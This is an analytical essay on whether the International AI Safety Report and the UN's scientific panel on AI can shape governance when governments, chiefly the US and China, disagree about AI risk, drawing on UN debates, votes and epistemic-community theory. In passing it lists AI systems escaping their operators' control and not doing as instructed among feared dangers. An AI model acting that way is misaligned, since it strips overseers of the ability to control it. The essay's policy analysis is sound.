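# Whether a Scientific Assessment Body Can Shape AI Governance When Governments Disagree About the Risk

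## Scientific assessments and the disagreement they are meant to help with

A scientific assessment body is a standing or recurring group of experts that reviews existing research for governments and reports what researchers know, what they dispute and what nobody knows yet. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) attribute the growing demand for such assessments to environmental problems that had become so entangled with energy, trade and population that officials could not devise a strategy without understanding the science. Artificial intelligence has two international assessments. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025.

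Both aim to establish a shared factual baseline, a set of findings that all parties to a negotiation accept as a starting point, whatever they conclude from it. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes a common, science-based picture as an important first step towards collective action, but one that does not guarantee it. The difficulty is that governments start with different beliefs about how soon dangerous systems will arrive, what the danger is and who should decide.

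The experts on such a body read and weigh other people's studies. Under the Bletchley mandate, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), they are to summarize the best existing research and make no policy recommendations. The UN panel's mandate uses the phrase "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that the findings should bear on decisions ministers face without telling them what to decide.

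The UN panel cannot order a company to do something, as a regulator can. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel states that it will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. Scientific assessment also differs from negotiation, in which governments bargain over what they will do, and from laboratory testing, which involves running models to produce new measurements. According to the UK government's announcement, governments and companies at Bletchley agreed a plan for testing models before and after release, and the scientific report was commissioned separately. The staffing overlaps a little, since the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models, also helps run the report's secretariat.

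An assessment body depends on what others have measured and chosen to publish. This is a serious limit in AI because companies hold much of the most recent data. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that government experts mostly receive the test results that developers decide to share.

### Risk premises

A risk premise is a government's belief about a danger, on which it bases its policy. It covers four questions: how probable the harm is, when it might come, what kind of harm it is, and who should bear the burden of precaution. Evidence helps answer some of these questions much more than others.

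Research can inform, but not settle, estimates of the probability that an untrained person will make a biological weapon with a model's help. Researchers can already test what a model will tell such a person. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems can supply expert-level laboratory instructions, and that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that new models would help novices. These findings fall well short of establishing a probability, because nobody knows quite how far material obstacles, such as obtaining and handling a pathogen, still hold people back. The United Nations panel's report lists the true extent of the risk among its evidence gaps. Later experiments could narrow the range of estimates, but they could not supply a frequency for a rare attack with no track record, so any number an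 expert gives will still rest partly on judgement.

A timeline premise is a belief about when AI systems of a given capability will exist. The panel's report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Researchers can measure that trend today, but not whether it will continue. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at the present rate or accelerate dramatically. Only later evidence can settle the matter, and by then a government that guessed wrong may have lost the time it needed to prepare. Both assessments call this the evidence dilemma, in which governments either act before the evidence is clear and risk entrenching a useless or harmful rule, or wait until it may be too late to act.

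Character premises concern the kind of catastrophe to fear, such as misuse, loss of human control, war between rivals or dependence on foreign technology, and whether the damage would be reversible. Governments with different character premises could accept the same figures and still draw very different conclusions. According to the panel's report, the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15 per cent, and the rest of the world had 10 per cent. A government that fears loss of control might find this concentration convenient, because only a few parties would have to agree to stop. One that fears dependence would see it as the danger and would want large clusters in many more countries.

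Governments can hold incompatible premises about AI risk, meaning beliefs that cannot all be true or that recommend opposite policies on the same evidence. Evidence can already settle whether a particular harm is occurring, as it has for criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks, but it cannot yet settle disagreements about some other dangers. Bengio and colleagues, who reviewed research published before December 2025, judged that the AI systems of that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. No study can establish which catastrophe a country should fear most, because the answer depends partly on the country's values and its position.

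The drawbacks of precaution are easiest to see with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Developers cannot recall such a model after release, and users can strip its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model. But open weights also help people with few resources, and the panel's report points out that they let a country keep sensitive data at home and use a model whose producer cannot cut off access. A ban on publishing the most capable models would reduce some misuse everywhere, but much of the burden would fall on countries without a leading developer of their own. Researchers can estimate that burden and identify who would bear it, but evidence cannot settle whether it is fair to ask those countries to bear it.

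Political speech mixes the four parts together. A minister who calls a risk "speculative" may believe it is unlikely or distant, or may simply object to paying for the remedy. An assessor can help judge how likely or distant the risk is, but can say little about the objection to paying.

### The International AI Safety Report

Twenty-nine countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, backed the report at Bletchley. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Britain provides the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

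The assessment covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The 2026 edition narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of capability and dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. It leaves broader concerns to other bodies, including the UN panel.

A team of more than 30 people writes the text under Bengio, the lead writers and the chapter leads. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists panel nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy economies. The list includes China but not the United States.

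Governments' nominees comment, but the writers decide how to respond, and the chair has final responsibility. The procedures, described in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), call for the writers to try to reach consensus and allow the text to record any remaining dissent. Ireland's representative published a short dissent from the interim version, objecting that its general tone was too negative. Pouget and colleagues saw a weakness in the arrangement itself because Britain had set the procedures alone, given the chair full editorial control and involved only a few dozen countries, most of them rich.

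### The UN panel

The UN's member states agreed to create a scientific panel in September 2024, as part of the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly set out the details in Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution provides for 40 members who serve for three years in their personal capacity, representing no government or employer. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN staff cannot be members, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest.

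More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over the United States' objection. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and in March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

Bengio thus leads both assessments. Two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report, which the panel cites as a source. Agreement between the two documents is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

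The panel must issue one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and it may add thematic briefs. It presents the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society meet there for up to two days a year. The Dialogue has no regulatory or enforcement powers either. Its first session was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel produced a preliminary report for that session within about three months of first convening, through one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. The report represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. A first comprehensive report will follow in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

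The resolution limits the panel to the non-military domain, so the preliminary report leaves out military AI and autonomous weapons. A government that mainly fears war between rivals will find little in the report about that risk. Under the resolution, the Assembly may also decide on the continuation of the panel's terms during a review of the Global Digital Compact in 2027, so the governments that receive the panel's findings can also decide its future.

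In some scientific assessments, the best known being those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), state delegates agree on the text of the summary, often line by line. Neither AI assessment uses this procedure. According to the United Nations FAQ, the AI panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Researchers commonly judge assessments by three qualities set out in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003). The work is based on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, an article on eruption warnings. *From regional climate models to usable information*, a climate-science article, defines information as credible if it meets scientific standards of plausibility and technical adequacy, salient if it is relevant to decision-makers' needs, and legitimate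 if the process behind it is fair, unbiased and considers the values, interests and concerns of those affected.

Information has to be good enough by all three standards at once, and different audiences apply them differently. Cash, Clark and colleagues also describe trade-offs, in which improving one quality can weaken another. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) applied similar aims to the UN panel before its creation, seeking to combine scientific rigour with political legitimacy and policy impact.

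Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries at the UN, recounts the negotiations over the panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have at least a limited channel for guiding the panel's administration. Northern governments fiercely opposed this because it might allow political influence. In this trade-off, the first position puts more weight on legitimacy and the second on credibility, and I don't think either is unreasonable.

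Industry ties are a second threat to the panel's credibility. According to Oweke, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, whose products the panel assesses. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* objects that the report names its donors without explaining how the panel manages their influence or decides what the report says when members disagree.

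An assessment's salience to governments depends on its scope. Pouget and colleagues warned that an assessment confined to the risks of advanced AI could frustrate countries that worry more about missing the technology's benefits. A broader assessment would take longer and give governments more to disagree about. Of the two existing assessments, one roughly fits the narrower scope and the other the broader one.

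### What "shaping" governance could mean

Whether an assessment body can shape AI governance depends on which effect is meant. The most demanding is changing officials' beliefs, so that they think a danger is more likely or nearer than they did before. Outsiders can rarely observe this directly and have to infer it from the reasons officials give and the choices they later make.

A change of agenda is easier to see, because anyone can check whether a topic is on a summit's programme. Governments can also adopt an assessment's vocabulary in their own documents. The term "evidence dilemma" already appears in both AI assessments, but Bengio led both, so this shows little about whether governments have adopted it.

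An assessment might also help negotiators draft treaty terms. It might help them estimate a threshold, the level of collective restraint needed to avoid a catastrophe, or write a conditional commitment, a duty that binds the parties only if a defined and observable event occurs. Experts could advise on how to detect the trigger, the event or measurement that brings the duty into force.

The last effect is on conduct, as when a state restricts a technology or a company holds back a model that it would otherwise have gone ahead with. An assessment may have some of these effects without the others. A government can adopt an assessment's vocabulary without changing its beliefs, and it can accept a conditional commitment because it expects the condition never to be met.

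## What governments say about AI risk, and where they part

Governments have publicly expressed their views on AI risk mainly through UN speeches and votes and through accounts of US–Chinese summits. In these statements they seldom estimate how likely a danger is or when it might arrive. They are much more explicit about which outcomes they fear and who should have authority over the technology.

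### The Security Council debate of September 2026

The sharpest public disagreement came on 23 September 2026, when France, as that month's president of the UN Security Council, convened a debate on AI and international security. Yoshua Bengio spoke as co-chair of the UN panel, along with the chief executives of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. 尚 and 谭 (2026) reported for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, that all four believed rapid progress in AI created risks and regulatory challenges. The American and Chinese speakers drew opposite conclusions from that progress.

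Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accepted that AI was advancing rapidly. He did not see this as a reason to pause development or constrain it through new global structures, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He cited President Trump's remark that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, but the Trump administration uses it for AI in general, so its use in an American statement is not a forecast that such systems will be built.

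China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly. He argued that exclusive technology blocs would split technical standards and endanger global security. CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, adds that he wanted a consensus-based global system of governance as soon as possible. According to Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he also urged governments to act against terrorists and criminal groups that misuse AI, to avoid an arms race in military AI, and to make sure that people always make the final decision.

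The two men did not disagree about who was ahead. Kratsios called the United States the leader, and Fu's complaint about monopoly makes little sense unless someone has a lead to protect. Kratsios saw global rules as a possible threat to that lead, but Fu considered the effort to preserve it dangerous in itself.

Other speakers took intermediate or different positions. The French foreign minister said that AI capabilities should develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, and he wanted common rules within the UN. Britain's Foreign Secretary told the Council that governments could not rely on companies alone to prevent a disaster (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The speech called for rigorous testing of frontier models, government insight into what developers are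 doing, and stronger defences, because people may misuse even a well-tested model. Russia's deputy ambassador put human control of AI first but, as 尚 and 谭 report, insisted that each state should decide on its own controls.

### Stated fears and missing dates

The Group of 77 (G77), the developing countries' bloc at the UN, is mainly concerned with exclusion. When the General Assembly created the scientific panel in August 2025, Iraq's delegate said on the group's behalf that AI's benefits depended on equitable access and on rules that keep existing divides from widening (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). Denmark, speaking for the European Union at the same meeting, referred to AI's effects on societies and human rights and stressed that the panel must be scientifically independent.

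India belongs to the G77 and has said little in its own name at these meetings. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes India as one of many countries that judge AI governance by who gets access to frontier models and on what terms.

The table below covers statements at the UN and around the US–Chinese summits. For India and the EU, it also draws on the Geneva article. "None" means that a government gave no such premise in these sources, though it may well have given one in a policy paper. The last column is an inference from what each government stressed most.

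| Government | Timeline premise | Character premise | Main fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No date; Trump claims a lead of a year or more over China | War or rivalry between powers; authoritarian influence over international bodies; misuse by terrorists | Losing its lead, or its authority over AI |
| China | No date; wants global rules "as soon as possible" | Dependence on foreign technology; arms race; misuse; loss of human control | A monopoly held by a few powers |
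| European Union | None | Effects on societies and human rights; "systemic risk" from the most capable models | None singled out |
| United Kingdom | No date; treats developers' warnings as urgent | Misuse; unsafe models | Companies left alone to prevent a disaster |
| Russia | None | Dependence on a few states and companies; loss of human control | Rules and technology dictated from abroad |
| India | None | None | Poor access to frontier models, according to GCSP |
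| G77 | None | Exclusion from the benefits of AI and from rule-making | A widening gap between rich and poor countries |

None of the seven gave a date by which it expects AI systems of a particular capability. Trump came closest when he told reporters in September that the United States was ahead of China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports, but the size of that lead doesn't indicate how soon dangerous systems will arrive. China's wish for early rules doesn't reveal a timeline either, because Chinese officials may believe that the danger is close, or they may want rules in place before the American lead becomes permanent.

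This makes it harder to use evidence to narrow the disagreement. Even a much better forecast of AI capabilities from the UN panel next year would not contradict any of these statements, so no government would have to withdraw anything it had told the others.

### Two votes on the scientific panel

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. AP reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. The Assembly had adopted the founding resolution without a vote six months earlier, but the United States asked for a vote on the appointments.

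The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel and its Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, and urged the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. In her view, the UN should not regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century. AP adds that she refused to cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection of members had not been transparent. None of these objections concerned a scientific finding, and the panel had not yet made any.

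Countries that welcomed the panel also spoke mostly about who would run it and whom it would serve. Britain urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. China wanted the panel to treat helping countries that lack AI expertise and infrastructure as a "core issue". Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the expert Russia nominated, who it said had close ties to Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank.

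The second vote took place in November in the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions and sends drafts to the full Assembly. Russia had introduced a draft on supporting the functioning of the panel and the Dialogue, according to the title given by 72news.ru. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) that the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, calls for wider access for developing nations and leaves out military uses. The draft also contains a clause on protecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*.

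The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. Brazil, China and India voted for it, and the United States, Britain and the EU opposed it. Russian outlets report 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, reports 47. The higher figure is probably correct, because it brings the total to 183 votes, about as many as states cast on two other texts at the same meeting. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

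The explanations governments gave for their votes point to a much narrower disagreement than the result alone, which would suggest that European support for the panel had collapsed in nine months. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Britain said that the text lacked consensus. Some countries that did not oppose the draft had similar reservations. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies, and Zambia abstained because there was no secure funding for poor countries to take part in the next Dialogue.

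The US delegation objected more to the content, arguing that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, dismissed the Western arguments as pretexts for delaying decisions on technology sharing and development aid. He may be partly right, since a government that dislikes a text's substance can often find fault with its procedure. But neither side in the committee argued that the panel had its facts wrong, and better science would not have changed many of these votes.

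### The US–Chinese dialogue

Two days after the Security Council debate, the American and Chinese governments agreed to discuss AI risk outside the UN. The agreement came out of Xi Jinping's three-day summit with Trump in Washington. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), a White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November. It also announced a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Unless those terms are defined, either government can stay silent about an incident without violating the agreement.

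Trump wanted to keep the arrangement narrow. According to CBS News, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American AI to a rival that was behind.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a fuller account of the US-China dialogue in prepared remarks in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected officials to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

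Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced little on AI that anyone can check. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both this and Xinhua's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Xinhua's account is broader but records a proposal by Xi, whereas Bessent described a joint agreement on military AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese summary of the meeting also promised more cooperation on AI. It found no major breakthrough and noted that the American government had yet to publish its own summary.

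Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither The Straits Times nor Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) mentions a dialogue session. Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and the three leaders declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Sputnik's summary of the declaration in *APEC Summit* (2026) lists no commitment on AI. Three days before the Trump–Xi meeting, the US Commerce Department published new rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed.

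### How incompatible the premises are

The governments' public statements rarely contradict one another on facts. American and Chinese officials agree that AI is advancing quickly, that the United States is ahead and that terrorists might misuse advanced models. They may privately disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but they have not made their estimates public.

They disagree about what to do. Faced with the same American lead, US officials reject global governance of AI, while Chinese officials want it soon. France wants development to go no faster than understanding, which conflicts directly with Kratsios's refusal to treat rapid progress as a reason for restraint. One agreement could include both the access the G77 wants and the testing Britain wants, provided that testing did not become a reason to withhold models from poorer countries. "Incompatible" therefore describes the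 American and Chinese positions on global governance well, but only partly describes the differences between the other governments.

A government's public statements and votes may also misrepresent what it believes. In late 2025 the General Assembly demanded that humans keep control over the command and communication systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. Some of them may have opposed the text because it linked this demand to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, and a year later Bessent was claiming an agreement with China on human involvement in military decisions. The votes therefore don't show that these governments want machines to control nuclear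 weapons.

At the same session the United States voted against a broader resolution on military AI, though it had supported a similar one in 2024. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the US delegation said the text might lead towards "a global governance regime" with central control of a critical technology. The Association links the reversal to Trump's aim of American dominance in AI. A new president had taken office between the two votes, which explains the change more simply than new evidence about the danger would.

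Some governments' stated premises are also convenient for them. China's warnings about monopoly support its case against American chip restrictions. Russia gives up little by denouncing the concentration of AI in a few countries, and although it has expressed concern for human control, it has not accepted new limits on its armed forces. Its UN ambassador has said that he sees no reason for further restrictions on military AI, according to 72news.ru. These fears may still be sincere, because a government can believe something that also serves its interests. A policy that requires some sacrifice is better evidence of belief. American export controls, for example, reduce American chipmakers' sales, which suggests that at least some officials do fear losing the lead.

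Other officials seem less convinced, or weigh that fear differently. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* relays an Associated Press report that Bessent was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delays in restricting certain exports by the chipmaker Nvidia. When reporters asked Trump about the divisions, he said he did not want to insult China just before his visit. In Europe, the French foreign minister's plea for restraint at the Security Council contrasts with France's earlier conduct. Chatham House, a London institute, recalls that France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, successfully lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act's requirements for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which developers build other products. So "the American position" or "the European position" may simply be the view of whichever ministry prevailed at the time.

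### Whether the major powers already agree on the gravest risks

According to an article republished by GCSP, governments are beginning to agree on the dangers of AI. The article, which promotes a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, identifies four dangers that recur across very different political systems: AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and systems that escape their operators' control. Its evidence comes mostly from laws and technical frameworks. South Korean rules and a Chinese technical framework both single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or more, and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress proposes a comparable threshold. A Trump executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to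 30 days' access to certain models before release.

These documents show that regulators in several countries have similar worries, but the documents differ greatly in legal force. The South Korean law is binding, the American scheme is voluntary, and the congressional bill was only a discussion draft. Some of the other evidence comes from an Emirati company, a Shanghai laboratory and the states of California and New York, none of which can commit a national government. The article concedes that the legal instruments are often incompatible and that loss of control is the most debated of the four dangers.

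Chatham House takes almost the opposite view. It describes a deadlock in which the American government sees no reason to constrain its own industry through a treaty, and the Chinese government cannot let outsiders inspect confidential models. It also argues that international agreements cannot proceed without shared basic assessments of risk. This last claim seems too strong, since the two governments agreed to set up the incident channel without publishing any common estimate of the danger. But a telephone line is far easier to accept than an inspection, and the channel does not refute the institute's narrower judgement that enforceable limits are politically unachievable for now.

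Governments agree most firmly on the risk of misuse by terrorists. In May 2026 Bessent announced that the United States and China would draw up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, and in September Fu called at the Security Council for action against the same groups. American, Chinese and Russian officials use similar words about human control but have not defined what it requires. There is less evidence of agreement on manipulation. Fu asked technology companies to counter misinformation, but Kratsios does not mention it in his reported remarks.

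The list of four also leaves out concentration of power, the danger that China and Russia attack most sharply in public and that the G77 raises as a question of access. The major powers agree on the gravest risks only if dependence on a few countries and companies is not counted among them. The governments that voted for the Russian draft in November would be unlikely to accept that exclusion.

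## The view that shared evidence makes agreement possible

Governments sometimes fail to cooperate because they do not understand a problem well enough to know what they want. Shared evidence should help in such cases, because officials who learn how a danger works may find that their country's interests differ from what they had assumed. If AI is one of these cases, the positions that the American and Chinese delegates took at the Security Council could change, at least in part.

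### Haas's epistemic communities

The political scientist Peter Haas developed the best-known theory of how shared evidence makes agreement possible. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, criticised theories that assume a state already knows its interests and how to pursue them. In technical fields, states often don't. Officials could want to protect their citizens and still not know how to respond to a suspected threat to the ozone layer. The ozone case later became the favourite example of the theory's supporters.

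For Haas, uncertainty arises because a policy's success may depend on what other states do and because its consequences may be numerous and hard to estimate. Raw data are little help with either problem, so officials need someone to explain how a process works, what else it affects and what is likely to follow from a given action.

In Haas's account, policymakers turn to an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project to which they apply their expertise. A whole profession rarely qualifies. Economists, for example, learn similar methods but want different things from policy, so Haas counted only subgroups such as the Keynesians as possible epistemic communities. Lobbyists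 also share a goal, but Haas expected that, unlike lobbyists, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their beliefs about causes.

The experts often gain influence after a shock, such as a failed policy or an alarming scientific report, makes officials doubt their own understanding. The experts then explain what caused the problem. They may tell officials what the country's interests are, or point out some aspect of the problem that helps officials work out those interests themselves. Some experts take posts in ministries and international secretariats, which helps their ideas outlast the crisis. The officials they persuade then influence other governments, and national policies begin to converge.

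Trade in services is one of the clearer cases. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, summarises research by William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis on how services entered the negotiations over the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main world trade treaty of the time. Governments had not discussed services as a form of trade before, and they thought opening those markets was risky. A group of specialists persuaded them that they would benefit, then lost influence once governments accepted the idea.

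To avoid crediting experts with policies that governments wanted anyway, Haas and his contributors compared officials' beliefs and behaviour over time, and compared countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. Haas also accepted that the distribution of power between states strongly affects how far governments follow expert advice. Expert agreement does not always favour cooperation. In negotiations over international commodity arrangements, new research led to a consensus that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and efforts to coordinate policy collapsed.

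### The argument applied to AI

Pouget and colleagues claim that shared scientific understanding was necessary for international progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation risks. The science and the progress occurred together in all three fields, which makes it plausible that the science helped but does not show that progress would have been impossible without it.

The proposal that follows from this view is to produce several complementary assessments. The Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative developed it from a workshop in July 2024. Pouget and colleagues argue that no single body can do everything governments need. Broad participation wins political support but slows the work, and admitting only peer-reviewed research would exclude much of the latest information, which companies hold. They therefore recommend a wide-ranging UN report, written by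 scientists and governments together over several years, and a separate annual report on the risks of advanced AI under the editorial control of independent academics. The two bodies could share advisers and sign an agreement on how the UN would use the annual findings, but each could publish without waiting for the other. They consider three possible hosts for the annual report (the OECD, the network of national AI safety institutes and the International Science Council) and find drawbacks in each.

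Writing the UN report with governments was supposed to be useful in itself, because the officials would get to know one another and meet again in other negotiations. The UN adopted the broad scope but left the writing to its 40 experts. This arrangement resembles the UN's committee on atomic radiation, where governments comment on drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues had thought that committee a poor model for AI.

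Secretary-General António Guterres presented the panel's first report on 1 July 2026 as an "authoritative reference point", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). He expected the Geneva dialogue the following week to begin turning the science into shared action. Mila, the Canadian research institute that Bengio founded, reports that he and Ressa called the document a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that do not develop advanced AI. They left out policy recommendations to keep it from becoming politicised.

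That choice also means the panel is not quite an epistemic community in Haas's sense, because its members have no common policy project. Other experts would have to argue for what should follow from its findings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of what AI researchers from many countries agree on, comes closer. It includes a claim of the kind Haas had in mind, that racing to build powerful AI may be against countries' own interests if it means cutting corners on risk management. An American official who accepted this would have a reason to slow down that did not involve surrendering authority to the UN.

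Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, thinks scientists lack a way to reach agreement. His paper *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), written before the UN created its panel, distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it. He regards the International AI Safety Report as the best available synthesis, but its large team already needs many months for that work. He would give the job of forming a consensus to NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. It could start with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates and surveys that show where researchers agree. The conference depends heavily on industry money, and Bommasani believes conflict-of-interest rules can deal with this. Governments that already suspect the companies' influence may not find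 such rules sufficient.

### How evidence might bring governments closer

Common definitions and measures are probably the least controversial things assessors can offer. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them by methods "reflecting the state of the art", but as Bommasani points out, scientists have not agreed which methods those are. If they did, regulators in Brussels and Beijing could run the same test and accept each other's results while keeping different rules about what to do next. They would not need a common definition of safety. This matters because China, as Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) notes, defines AI risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty and social stability than Western governments do. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations now appears in several countries'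 documents, but that may not reflect scientific agreement. Researchers still dispute whether the amount of computation used in training is a good guide to a model's risk, and regulators may simply have copied the figure from a Biden administration executive order.

Experts can also rule out the least defensible claims. Haas thought that they influence policy partly by showing officials which options will not work before they choose. At the launch of the UN report, Ressa told reporters that no expert could promise that the most advanced systems would do as instructed, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). A minister who called control a solved problem would now be contradicting the panel. If this had an effect, such claims would become rarer in official speeches, even from governments that found them convenient. There may be few to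 remove, since governments have made few refutable claims about AI risk. And because the panel's findings need broad consensus, they are likely to exclude only claims that hardly any expert defends.

Guterres and Ressa put more weight on the political damage a government risks by denying the danger. "We can no longer say we did not know," Guterres told reporters. The UN sent the report to all 193 member states and published it, so after an accident an opposition politician or journalist can ask a minister why the government ignored the warning. Ministers who expect that question might act earlier. Evidence of this effect would include parliamentary questions that cite the panel, or officials who no longer claim there is no evidence of a danger but object that the remedy costs too much. That change in officials' position would help negotiators, who could then discuss the cost.

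It is harder for a government to deny findings it has endorsed. Bommasani explains that delegates are not supposed to reopen the climate panel's approved summaries in later UN negotiations, but a government that dislikes the AI panel's report can say it never agreed to the text.

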